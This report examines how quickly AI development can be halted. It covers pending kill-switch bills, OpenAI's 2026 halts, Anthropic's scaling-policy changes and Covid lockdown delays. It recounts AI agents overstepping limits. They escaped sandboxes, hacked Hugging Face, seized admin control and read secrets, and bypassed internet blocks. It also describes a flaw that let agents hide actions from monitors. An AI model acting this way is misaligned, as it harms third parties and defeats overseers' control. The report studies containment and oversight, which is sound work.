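Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has objected that a switch is not enough. Much of the case for the Off Switch supports his point, since Barnett and Scher want institutions that can monitor AI as well as stop it. A shutdown order under either bill goes mainly to the company responsible. If a model has copied its own weights to somebody else's computers, which the AI Kill Switch Act lists as a form of losing control, the copy could keep running after the company switches off its own servers. An order given before the copying would still be useful, so this is more a reason to build other safeguards too, and to give the order early, than a reason to do without a switch.

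### Still in committee

None of these American bills had become law by late November 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted the House to pass it before the Congress ended on 3 January, according to Broadband Breakfast. A bill that Congress hasn't passed by then dies and must be reintroduced. Lieu will be better placed to do that, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will control the House from January.

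In September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kennedy's bill had lost its faster route, but the Senate could still take it up through the ordinary process, which is much slower. Wider talks on AI safety between Republican and Democratic senators had also stalled. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

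One of the main disputes over the House bills is about whether federal law should limit state AI rules, not about emergencies. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting and outside audits. Lieu would reject a law that made federal standards a ceiling on state requirements. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would keep stricter state laws, but a week later she had not published the bill text, and it was uncertain whether Obernolte would support her version.

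## How quickly companies have halted their own training

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its own training after AI agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, running programs and using other tools. No government ordered either halt. OpenAI has published times for parts of both halts, and these times are probably the most direct evidence of how quickly a company can stop training when it wants to.

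### What it costs to stop a run

Engineers have to be able to interrupt a long training run anyway, because some chips always fail when tens of thousands of them work together for weeks. The software therefore saves a copy of the partly trained model at intervals, along with everything needed to resume training. A company that stops a run abruptly loses only the computing done since the last save, and it can avoid almost all of that loss by saving first.

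The chips still cost money while they sit idle. OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far to build Astra, the flagship model it released in September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose a company rents 100,000 chips at $3 an hour each (an assumed price, since contracts vary) and saves its training progress every hour.

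| Cost of a stop | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing lost since the last save, on average | $150,000 |
| One hour of idle chips | $300,000 |
| One day of idle chips | $7.2 million |
| Two weeks of idle chips | About $101 million |

The last figure is probably too high, because a company can give idle chips other work, and OpenAI continued smaller runs during its summer halts. But the table leaves out the cost of releasing a product late. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused great cost and delay, without giving a figure. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that experts put the cost of the computing OpenAI used to investigate its July incident at between $4 million and $15 million, which does not include the cost of the halted training.

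On these numbers, stopping for an hour over a false alarm would cost about $450,000. If ignoring a real alarm leads to a two-week halt, stopping is worthwhile whenever the alarm has more than about a 1 in 220 chance of being real. The same stop would cost much less for a smaller run.

But the saved copy is useful only if the company still trusts the model. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, and a model that has learned to cheat will still do so when the run restarts. The company then has to go back to an older copy or abandon the model, and either can waste weeks of computing.

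### The attack on Hugging Face

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents in many of those runs were supposed to work alone and offline, but they began leaving messages for one another on an internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both problems at about that time, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the people who later led the incident response did not know how significant the messages were.

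OpenAI's August technical report describes a security alert on 27 June, which staff traced to ExploitGym, a test of how well models can break into software. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the internal service they had been using. Staff found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the service, so they rebuilt it and resumed the hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

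Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems while looking for answers to the test. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data.

OpenAI's security tools raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They compared findings with Hugging Face and realised that both companies were probably investigating the same attack.

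Detection took about twelve days if we count from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet, and 55 days if we count from their first access on 26 May. In either case, OpenAI had evidence long before it understood what it meant. The on-call team in June could have stopped the test, and on the figures above, a precautionary stop would have been well worth making. But they were judging one odd alert, without knowing what the other team had seen in May.

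OpenAI says the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had studied this incident to improve the system's ability to spot this kind of behaviour.

#### From the alert to the last copy

In the five and a half hours between the alert on 19 July and the first stops, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. One agent created an administrator account at 16:48, and staff did not delete it until 00:55 the next morning. Stopping a run does not remove what its agents have left elsewhere, just as pushing in a reactor's control rods does not remove the heat in the fuel. In the first hours of 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

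They then had to find every job that used the model behind most of the attack. By 23 July they reported that they had shut down all work involving that model's family, and they locked the weights away. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been getting little use.

The first stops took hours, but the last came nine days after OpenAI recognised the attack. A run on 100,000 chips is hard to overlook, but a research company also runs many smaller jobs, and OpenAI was still developing a tool to find and halt evaluations across the whole company. Barnett and colleagues expect a larger version of this problem if an AI system spreads across personal computers.

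### Two weeks without reinforcement learning

Straight after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed the paused jobs one by one. At some point it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

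The announcement does not say when the two weeks began or ended. Its wording suggests they were over by 18 August, in which case the pause began by 4 August, at most 15 days after OpenAI recognised the attack. It could have begun on 20 July. The announcement also does not say how long the runs took to stop after the order was given, which would be the most useful figure for estimating compliance time.

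OpenAI held its largest RL run back for longer, until 28 August, 39 days after it recognised the attack. In August the company called this run "planned", which suggests that it had not started, but in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, it wrote that it had "restarted" a previously paused run. The difference matters because delaying a run that has not begun is the easiest kind of stop, as it was in 2010 for a drilling company that had yet to begin its well. On 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

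It's also hard to say which danger prompted the pause. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules and voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the model's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. If the pause was partly about Astra, the decision may have been quicker than the dates suggest.

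Much of the work was still on hold when OpenAI announced the pause. Mia Glaese, who leads its safety and alignment work, said in August that "we are very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast, a technology news site.

### The run that kept going

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post. It should have had no live internet access, but it found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alert twelve minutes later, at 10:02, and a human reviewer confirmed it three minutes after that, according to Infobae's *OpenAI frenó el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados tras un escape* (2026). The run continued until 12:34, about two and a half hours after the alert.

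According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an OpenAI training run should have stopped automatically after an agent got around its internet restrictions, but it didn't. Staff were then confused about whether it should stop at all, and somebody eventually stopped it by hand. Since August, OpenAI had expected staff who received one of its most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert was in that class, staff should have stopped the run by about 10:35 and were two hours late.

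A pre-agreed trigger normally removes the delay in deciding to stop, but here the trigger failed and seems to have made the delay longer. People who expect a machine to stop itself may assume that if it is still running, it should be. In March 2020, staff at the futures exchange CME halted trading by hand only about a minute late, because they already knew they had to stop.

People probably spent most of the two and a half hours deciding, though OpenAI's description does not separate that time from the time the run took to stop. Ending a run that one company controls should take minutes, and nothing in the published account suggests that staff tried to stop it and failed.

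By 25 September OpenAI had extended the stop to all other training, evaluation and tool-using work on its most capable models, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the wider pause lasted between six and eleven days.

Although its scoring system had already penalised the behaviour, the company said it would never resume training the model involved, so having saved copies of that run made no difference.

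| Stage | Hacking tests, July | RL training, July and August | Single run, 20 September | Most capable models, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | 11½ days to the alert, 12 to the link with Hugging Face | Same attack, then concern about Astra from 7 August | 12 minutes to the alert, 15 to a person's confirmation | Same incident |
| Decision delay | Up to 5½ hours after the alert | Not disclosed, but apparently 15 days at most | Most of 2½ hours | Unclear, but 5 days at most |
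| Compliance time | New tests blocked by 20 July, last related model shut down on 29 July | Not disclosed | Unclear, probably minutes | Unclear |
| Exit | Tests still disabled in late July | After two weeks, but 28 August for the largest run | None, because OpenAI abandoned the run | 1 October |

OpenAI's detection time fell from days in July to minutes in September. Some of the improvement must come from the monitoring that OpenAI added, since in July it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning during the hacking tests. But the September agent acted alone and did nothing as elaborate as the group that attacked Hugging Face, so one quick alert is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI would notice a more careful agent.

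### What OpenAI built before it restarted

Both halts began as stop orders, but OpenAI had to build things before it could end them. Most of the work in the summer went into keeping agents confined and noticing when they got out:

- Any run in which a model writes and executes code now needs a more strongly isolated virtual computer.
- Two separate layers of controls stand between riskier runs and the internet, so that an agent which gets through one does not get out.
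- OpenAI removed shared services that agents might be able to exploit, including the one they had used to exchange messages.
- Automated monitors examine the reasoning and actions of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the July attack, whenever they use tools in RL training or evaluations. For Astra the monitoring covers all use with tools.
- Serious alerts page safety, security and research staff at any hour, and the 30-minute rule applies.

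On 26 August OpenAI was still developing its company-wide tool for halting evaluations quickly, along with software that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered an alert. Two days later, having judged that it could contain its agents, it restarted its largest RL run. An automatic stop failed in September, but this may be unrelated, because the failure was in a training run and the unfinished tools were for evaluations.

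The monitoring also has a running cost, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20 per cent of the computing that the monitored models use. If half of the 100,000 chips in the earlier example run a model while it attempts tasks, the monitors would need another 10,000 chips, at $720,000 a day. After 140 days, they would have cost as much as leaving every chip idle for two weeks. For a company that expects to train models for years, the conditions for restarting may cost more than the stop.

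After the September incident, OpenAI added two more independent layers of blocking and limited its training environments to a short list of approved internet addresses. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws in its own systems before resuming training with internet access blocked. Its safety case for the run, the argument that it was safe to proceed, had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded.

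OpenAI built all this faster than the TSA staffed its checkpoints, which took 14 months. It already had the engineers and computing power, and it needed nobody else's permission. It also moved staff from other projects to security, which is easier when some of a company's usual work has stopped.

### Four things a company can pause

Training, evaluation, internal use and release are separate activities, and stopping one may do little about the others. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a ban on releasing it would have changed nothing. The attack happened during an evaluation, so an order against training alone would have let the test continue, although the agents had picked up some of their habits in training.

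Internal use can be dangerous too. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model trained for long tasks failed during limited use by staff in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and restored some of it after adding monitoring and giving users more control. Infobae separately reports that in May an internal model put a researcher's access key in a public code repository after the researcher had twice told it to do the work itself. OpenAI cancelled all its staff's access keys as a precaution and took the model out of service for two weeks.

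Of the four, a delayed release is the easiest for outsiders to see and for companies to present as caution. OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened its safeguards, but some training and testing of the model continued in the meantime.

OpenAI's summer pause covered reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment. Its announcement did not mention stopping pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and the company kept selling its products and doing other research. Recent gains in AI come increasingly from post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, so the pause may still have slowed the company more than its narrow scope suggests. The September pause covered all training, but only of the most capable models.

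Anthropic paused a different mix of activities. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin a review, which found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached the internet during hacking tests and broken into real systems, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were misconfigured. One older model kept attacking after recognising that the system was probably real, while a newer one stopped when it worked this out.

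At the end of August, Anthropic said that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments, the sets of tasks on which it trains models, for several weeks. This statement is too vague to time the stages, but the delay in detection is broadly clear. Anthropic found these incidents by searching its records after another company admitted to a similar problem, much as OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only after Hugging Face announced it.

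### Halting by choice

These cases suggest that a company can stop a single run within hours, even when its automatic stop fails and its staff are unsure what to do. They are much weaker evidence of how long a government would need to stop an unwilling company. OpenAI chose what to pause and when to restart. It also had strong reasons to act, since its agents had broken into another company and it could not rule out another break-in.

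The pauses were also short. A company can probably pause for two weeks, or even the 39 days for which OpenAI held back its largest run, without falling far behind its competitors. Holding a run back for a year while rivals train freely would be much harder, and written promises to do so have not always lasted. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that companies and countries needed to start developing tools to slow down together, according to Forlini. Those tools did not yet exist, which supports the view that a general halt still has to be built.

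Nobody outside OpenAI could easily have confirmed that training had stopped. The company announced the summer pause when it was apparently already over, and it did not say until 23 October that the September pause had ended on 1 October. By contrast, customers noticed the same evening when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. OpenAI's published times look honest, since a company trying to flatter itself would probably not have reported that a run continued for two and a half hours after a reviewer had confirmed the alert, but they are the company's own times for events inside its data centres.

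OpenAI did bring in outsiders. CrowdStrike, a security company, checked its main findings about the July attack. The research organisations METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under human control, investigated how the agents had behaved and published their own report in August. That report was about the agents' behaviour, not about whether OpenAI's new defences were good enough to restart training.

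On 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems they had done earlier in the year. They had found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

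## The delay before anyone gives the order

In September 2026, OpenAI's staff probably spent far longer deciding to end a training run than ending it. Governments were also slow to order Covid lockdowns in 2020. Schools and shops closed within days of the orders, but the orders came weeks after the first warnings. Counting only the time taken to comply therefore makes those stops look much faster than they were.

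### Why officials wait

An official who closes a city's restaurants knows by the evening that the owners, waiters and suppliers are losing money, and they can go on television and say so. The people who would have caught the disease in those restaurants don't know it, and the official can't identify them. If the closure works, the hospitals don't fill up, and critics can argue that the danger was never serious.

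Waiting is easier to defend than giving the order. An official who waits has saved the city a lot of money if the danger turns out to be small. If it turns out to be large, voters may blame her, but they will also blame everyone else who waited, and she can say the evidence was unclear at the time.

Waiting can also be the right decision. In a week, a ministry may learn that a disease is mild, and people would soon stop listening to an official who closed the city at every rumour. The harm from waiting a week depends on how quickly the danger grows. In a statement published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), an epidemiologist from Imperial College London's modelling group estimated that infections in mid-March 2020 were doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days. At that rate, a week of waiting multiplies infections by between 3.2 and 3.7. Waiting to ground an aircraft type with a rare fault is also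 dangerous, but each week of delay adds about the same risk.

Scientists also wait for one another's results. The same witness complained that British advisory committees wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before confirming a finding. The Imperial group published its first estimate of the share of infected people who would die on 11 February, but the committee on modelling did not report its own estimates until after 1 March. Waiting guards against relying on one group that can be badly wrong, but at the growth rate of mid-March, infections would rise more than twentyfold in 19 days.

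### From first cases to lockdown

Wuhan, Italy and the United Kingdom each had an early warning, when doctors confirmed the first cases, and a later one that was much harder to dismiss. The date of the first British cases comes from a timeline in The Independent.

| | First known cases | Later warning | Lockdown order | Days from first cases | Days from later warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan | 31 December 2019: the city announces a cluster of unexplained pneumonia | 20 January: officials confirm that the virus spreads between people | 23 January | 23 | 3 |
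| Italy | 30 January: two tourists in Rome have the virus | 21 February: a local outbreak appears in Lombardy | 9 March | 39 | 17 |
| United Kingdom | 29 January: two visitors test positive | 13 March: officials realise how far the virus has spread | 23 March | 54 | 10 |

Wuhan's figure of three days understates its government's delay, because some of the city's doctors had warned colleagues about the disease in December and the police had reprimanded one of them. The figures for Italy and Britain are also too low, since the announcement of 31 December was a warning to them too. Counting from that day, Italy took 69 days and Britain 83.

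Italy sealed off 11 towns, with about 50,000 inhabitants in total, on 23 February, two days after the Lombardy outbreak came to light. The government took another two weeks to close the whole country of 60 million people.

Britain's scientific advisory group for emergencies, SAGE, held its first precautionary meeting on the virus on 22 January, according to *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), part of the official inquiry's report. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, did not chair the government's emergency committee on it until 2 March, according to *Government response to COVID-19 was 'too little too late', inquiry concludes* (Ireland, 2025). Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that much of the early delay was a failure of detection. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* lists limited testing, poor surveillance, misleading assurances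 from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared.

Hallett called 13 March a "watershed moment", according to The Irish Times' *UK Covid-19 inquiry political response under Boris Johnson was too little* (2025). The government asked people to keep their distance on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March. Hallett also found no basis in behavioural science for the theory of "behavioural fatigue", which held that people would tire of restrictions that began too early.

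Autumn 2020 is better evidence of hesitation, because by then governments were familiar with the virus and had far more tests. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the Welsh government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions, but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" lockdown until 23 October. The UK government chose weak restrictions for England despite warnings. The inquiry concluded that a brief lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the one that began there on 5 November. Scotland brought in strict local measures quickly and avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

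### Copying the neighbours

Other governments' orders seem to have helped end the hesitation in March. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) recorded when 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted each of five nationwide measures between 15 January and 30 March 2020: closing schools, closing workplaces, cancelling public events, restricting movement and starting a public information campaign. Almost 80 per cent of the countries adopted the same four measures within two weeks, although their hospitals, populations and numbers of infections differed widely.

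To find out why, they used an event history model, which counts time from a country's first reported case and estimates what changes the rate at which countries that have not yet acted adopt a measure. Each earlier adoption in the same region raised that rate by about 32 per cent, with a plausible range of 13 to 54 per cent. Three earlier adoptions would therefore make a country about 2.3 times as likely to act on any given day. A country's own death rate was a poor predictor of when it acted.

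More democratic countries were slower to act. Each extra point on a 100-point index of electoral democracy lowered the rate at which countries acted by about 6 per cent, though the true effect could plausibly be close to zero. Leaders in strong democracies must deal with courts, opposition parties and a free press, and risk losing office if the public dislikes the restrictions. More democratic countries were also more sensitive to what their neighbours did.

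Sebhatu and colleagues think that leaders who were unsure what worked copied others partly to avoid looking like laggards. Once neighbouring countries have closed their schools, an official who keeps hers open has to explain why. Neighbours may also have acted at around the same time because the epidemic reached them at around the same time. The results held after accounting for each country's deaths and the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on 11 March. But recorded deaths were a poor measure of infections that month, and governments watching Italian hospitals fill up were learning what could happen in their own countries. The study is therefore stronger evidence that countries acted at around the same time than that they copied each other blindly.

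*Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), by Luigi Curini, Gianmarco Daniele and Piero Stanig, followed OECD countries until March 2022. It found that governments imitated one another when tightening COVID restrictions but not when reopening, according to PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening*. This fits the idea that leaders were avoiding blame, because a leader who reopened first would have to answer for the next wave.

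### What a week's delay cost

Hallett, the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that Britain should have locked down a week earlier. In her statement on the inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, she said that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48 per cent, or about 23,000, based on modelling by the Imperial group.

In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation wrote to the inquiry with two criticisms of how its report presented this figure (*Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*). The executive summary overstated the figure's certainty by saying that modelling had "established" it. The regulator had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, the Imperial professor who gave the evidence, that the model moved the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier as well as the lockdown. The inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was too definitive,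 but said that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence and that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made the point about voluntary measures clear (Connah, in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*).

The criticism about the voluntary measures matters more for the question of delay. In the model's alternative history, the government issues its advice on 9 March, four days before officials realised how far the virus had spread. Some of the 23,000 deaths were therefore due to a lack of information rather than hesitation. A lockdown on 16 March without the earlier advice would presumably have saved fewer people.

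The size of the effect also depends on the model. If an epidemic doubles every four days, acting a week earlier would, by simple arithmetic, prevent about 70 per cent of the later deaths, well above the model's 48 per cent. Johnston (2026) reports in *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* that two academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as settled fact.

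An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) criticizes Hallett's inquiry for ignoring cost-benefit studies, some of which concluded that lockdowns did far more harm than good. If those studies are right, a late order may have been better than an early one. But Hallett found that earlier voluntary restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary, so opponents of lockdowns also have a reason to wish the government had acted sooner.

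### After the announcement

The orders also took days to carry out. Johnson announced the lockdown on the evening of 23 March, but the regulations that let the police enforce it in England took effect on 26 March. Italy restricted movement from 10 March and closed most shops and restaurants two days later. It did not order non-essential factories to close until 22 March, and gave them until the 25th to wind down.

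Any gap between announcing an order and enforcing it gives people time to get around it. When a draft of the order closing Lombardy leaked on the evening of 7 March, some people in Milan hurried onto trains south, much as shareholders sell before a trading halt. The results of lockdowns took even longer to appear. Daily deaths in Britain kept rising until about 8 April, because most of those who died in early April had caught the virus weeks before.

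Governments also used lockdowns in place of a response they had not built. With enough tests and contact tracers, officials can isolate infected people and their contacts and leave everyone else alone. Britain stopped testing and tracing most suspected cases in the community on 12 March, when it could process only a few thousand tests a day. England's national tracing service opened on 28 May, 66 days after the lockdown began. Until then, the government kept almost everybody at home because it couldn't tell who was infected, much as Ben Sliney had ordered every aircraft to land in 2001.

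South Korea expanded its testing and tracing after a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, and never ordered a national lockdown in 2020. The comparison with Britain is imperfect, because South Korea also closed schools and used phone and bank-card records in ways that many Europeans would have resisted. But it suggests that some of the work that would have shortened Britain's lockdown, or made it unnecessary, had to be done years earlier.

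### Promising to pause

Some AI companies have tried to shorten the delay in deciding by promising in advance to pause. A company names a dangerous ability that a future model might have, lists the safeguards such a model would need, and periodically tests its models for the ability. It promises to stop training or releasing models if the ability arrives before the safeguards do. Like a stock exchange setting a circuit breaker, the company makes the hard choice in advance, while no product is at stake, and later only has to check whether the condition holds.

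Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

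Anthropic loosened some of the triggers within about a year. Under its original policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help automatically brought in stricter safeguards. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version required only more testing and faster preparation in that case. The company also raised the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six. It explained that the self-copying threshold had been set too low to justify the stricter safeguards, and that the shorter interval had made its teams rush.

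Both reasons are plausible, since stock exchanges have also had to change badly placed triggers. But the American exchanges need a regulator's approval to change their triggers, while Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy.

### Dropping the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped the general promise to pause. The company said that the overall danger depends on all the leading developers, and that if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

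The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Two narrower promises to delay remained in it, and both concern models that could dramatically accelerate the work of the best research teams:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
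- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic expected that it would often lack the information to know whether either case applied and would have to use its best judgement. Anthropic says it had published three more versions of the policy by 26 May.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that no company's safety promises were worth anything. They have a good case on the timing. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so the problem it described in 2026 was already visible when it made the promise. It also withdrew the promise before the situation it feared had tested it, since it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

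In Anthropic's defence, admitting that it would not keep a promise is better than letting people rely on that promise. A company that paused alone for a year would probably lose staff, customers and influence to its rivals. But any company can think of itself as the responsible one, and if they all reason this way, none will pause.

The argument about rivals is also weaker for some dangers than for others. If several companies sell models that could help someone make a biological weapon, a pause by one of them may achieve little, because the person can use another company's model. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the danger came from OpenAI's own computers, so the company could reduce it by stopping its own runs, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in August 2026, six months after dropping its general promise, so a company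 may still stop without such a promise when the danger comes from its own systems.

### Who decides that the condition holds

A pre-agreed trigger removes the delay only if somebody can tell quickly that its condition holds. A circuit breaker does this by comparing two numbers every second. Anthropic's first threshold for weapons is met when a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. To check that, a company has to design tests, run them and argue about what the results mean. Anthropic wrote in February that it could not yet say in much detail which evaluations would show whether a model had passed a threshold. It also warned that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

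Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decide whether the company's assessment of its risks is good enough. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the decision to go ahead rests heavily on the claim that rivals' models are just as dangerous. In some cases an outside reviewer must comment publicly but cannot veto the decision. So the people with the most to lose from a pause make the main judgement, and an official reluctant to order a stop can now hesitate earlier, over whether the threshold has been crossed.

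False alarms make that hesitation easier to justify. Suppose that one in 20 new models has a dangerous ability, and that a test detects it nine times out of ten but also wrongly flags one in ten harmless models. Of 1,000 models, the test would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. About two in three alarms would be false, and managers who had twice paused for nothing would be tempted to explain away the next alarm, even if it was real.

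Even a simple numerical threshold doesn't guarantee a prompt stop if people still have to act on it. On 3 March 2021, Germany's federal and state governments agreed on an "emergency brake" that would bring back Covid restrictions wherever weekly infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 people for three days. Cases passed that level nationally later in the month, but some states delayed or softened the restrictions. The federal parliament then passed a law that applied the brake automatically from 24 April, more than seven weeks after the agreement.

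Companies can make delay harder by changing what happens when they are unsure. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold, so an inconclusive test counted against the model. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts also makes pausing the default. An incident, such as an agent reaching the internet, is easier to confirm than a model's ability, though in September OpenAI's staff were slow to act even on a confirmed alert.

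Another remedy is to let people who lose nothing by stopping decide whether to stop. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ultimately decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether those arguments are adequate. Outsiders could hesitate too, and unless they already had access to the models and experience testing them, they would spend the first days of an emergency learning. The order against Fable 5 carried the opposite risk of acting too soon, since officials acted within a day on evidence that specialists later disputed.

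## Whom an order to stop AI reaches

A government that has decided to halt AI still has to find whoever is running it and make them obey. For Fable 5, that took one letter to one company. That letter would not have stopped a model in a Shanghai data centre or a copy someone had already downloaded.

| Who runs the model | Order that could work | Likely time to take effect | What must exist first |
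|---|---|---|---|
| One company, on servers it controls | A direct order to the company | Hours | A legal power over the company |
| Every frontier developer in one country | The same order to each, and to their data centres | Days, if nobody resists | A law that covers training, a list of large data centres, and inspectors |
| Developers in a rival country | None, so the governments have to agree | Months or years of talks, then days | An agreement and a way to check it |
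| Anyone with an open-weight or stolen copy | None for existing copies, though officials can forbid the next release | Hours for a release that hasn't happened, perhaps never for existing copies | Well-guarded weights and controls on the chips that run them |

Only the withdrawal of a single company's model has a track record, so the other times are guesses.

### One holdout or one success

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer used two examples to show how joint efforts can fail in different ways. In the first, residents of a low, round island each own a wedge of land and build the sea wall along their own stretch of shore. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so the resident who built least determines how safe everyone is. In the second, missile batteries around a city fire at a single incoming warhead, and the city survives if any one of them hits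 it.

If the fear is that somebody will build an AI that nobody can control, a halt has to stop every frontier developer, because one that carried on could build it. By contrast, many of the Covid vaccine projects that began in 2020 failed, and this hardly mattered once a few had succeeded.

Suppose ten developers each have a 90 per cent chance of obeying a halt and decide independently. The chance that all ten obey is only 35 per cent. If ten independent vaccine projects each have a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one vaccine is 89 per cent. Adding an eleventh developer makes the halt less likely to hold, while adding an eleventh project makes a vaccine more likely. Stop orders usually have the advantage of needing few people to agree, but a halt across many developers does not.

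Hirshleifer found that people left to themselves come closer to contributing enough when the weakest contribution decides the result, as with a sea wall, than when the best one does, because a resident who skimps on the wall floods their own house too. But that resident saves only the cost of some bricks, whereas a developer who ignores a halt might gain its rivals' customers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the gloomier comparison of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. Which comparison fits depends on how dangerous the developers think the technology is. A developer that expects an uncontrolled AI to ruin it too has little reason to carry on alone.

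A partial halt is also more useful than the sea wall comparison suggests. If the only holdout is a year behind the leaders, halting the leaders gains up to a year. Some dangers, such as agents escaping from tests, add up across companies, so each run that stops removes part of the risk, much as each landing did in 2001.

### Every developer in one country

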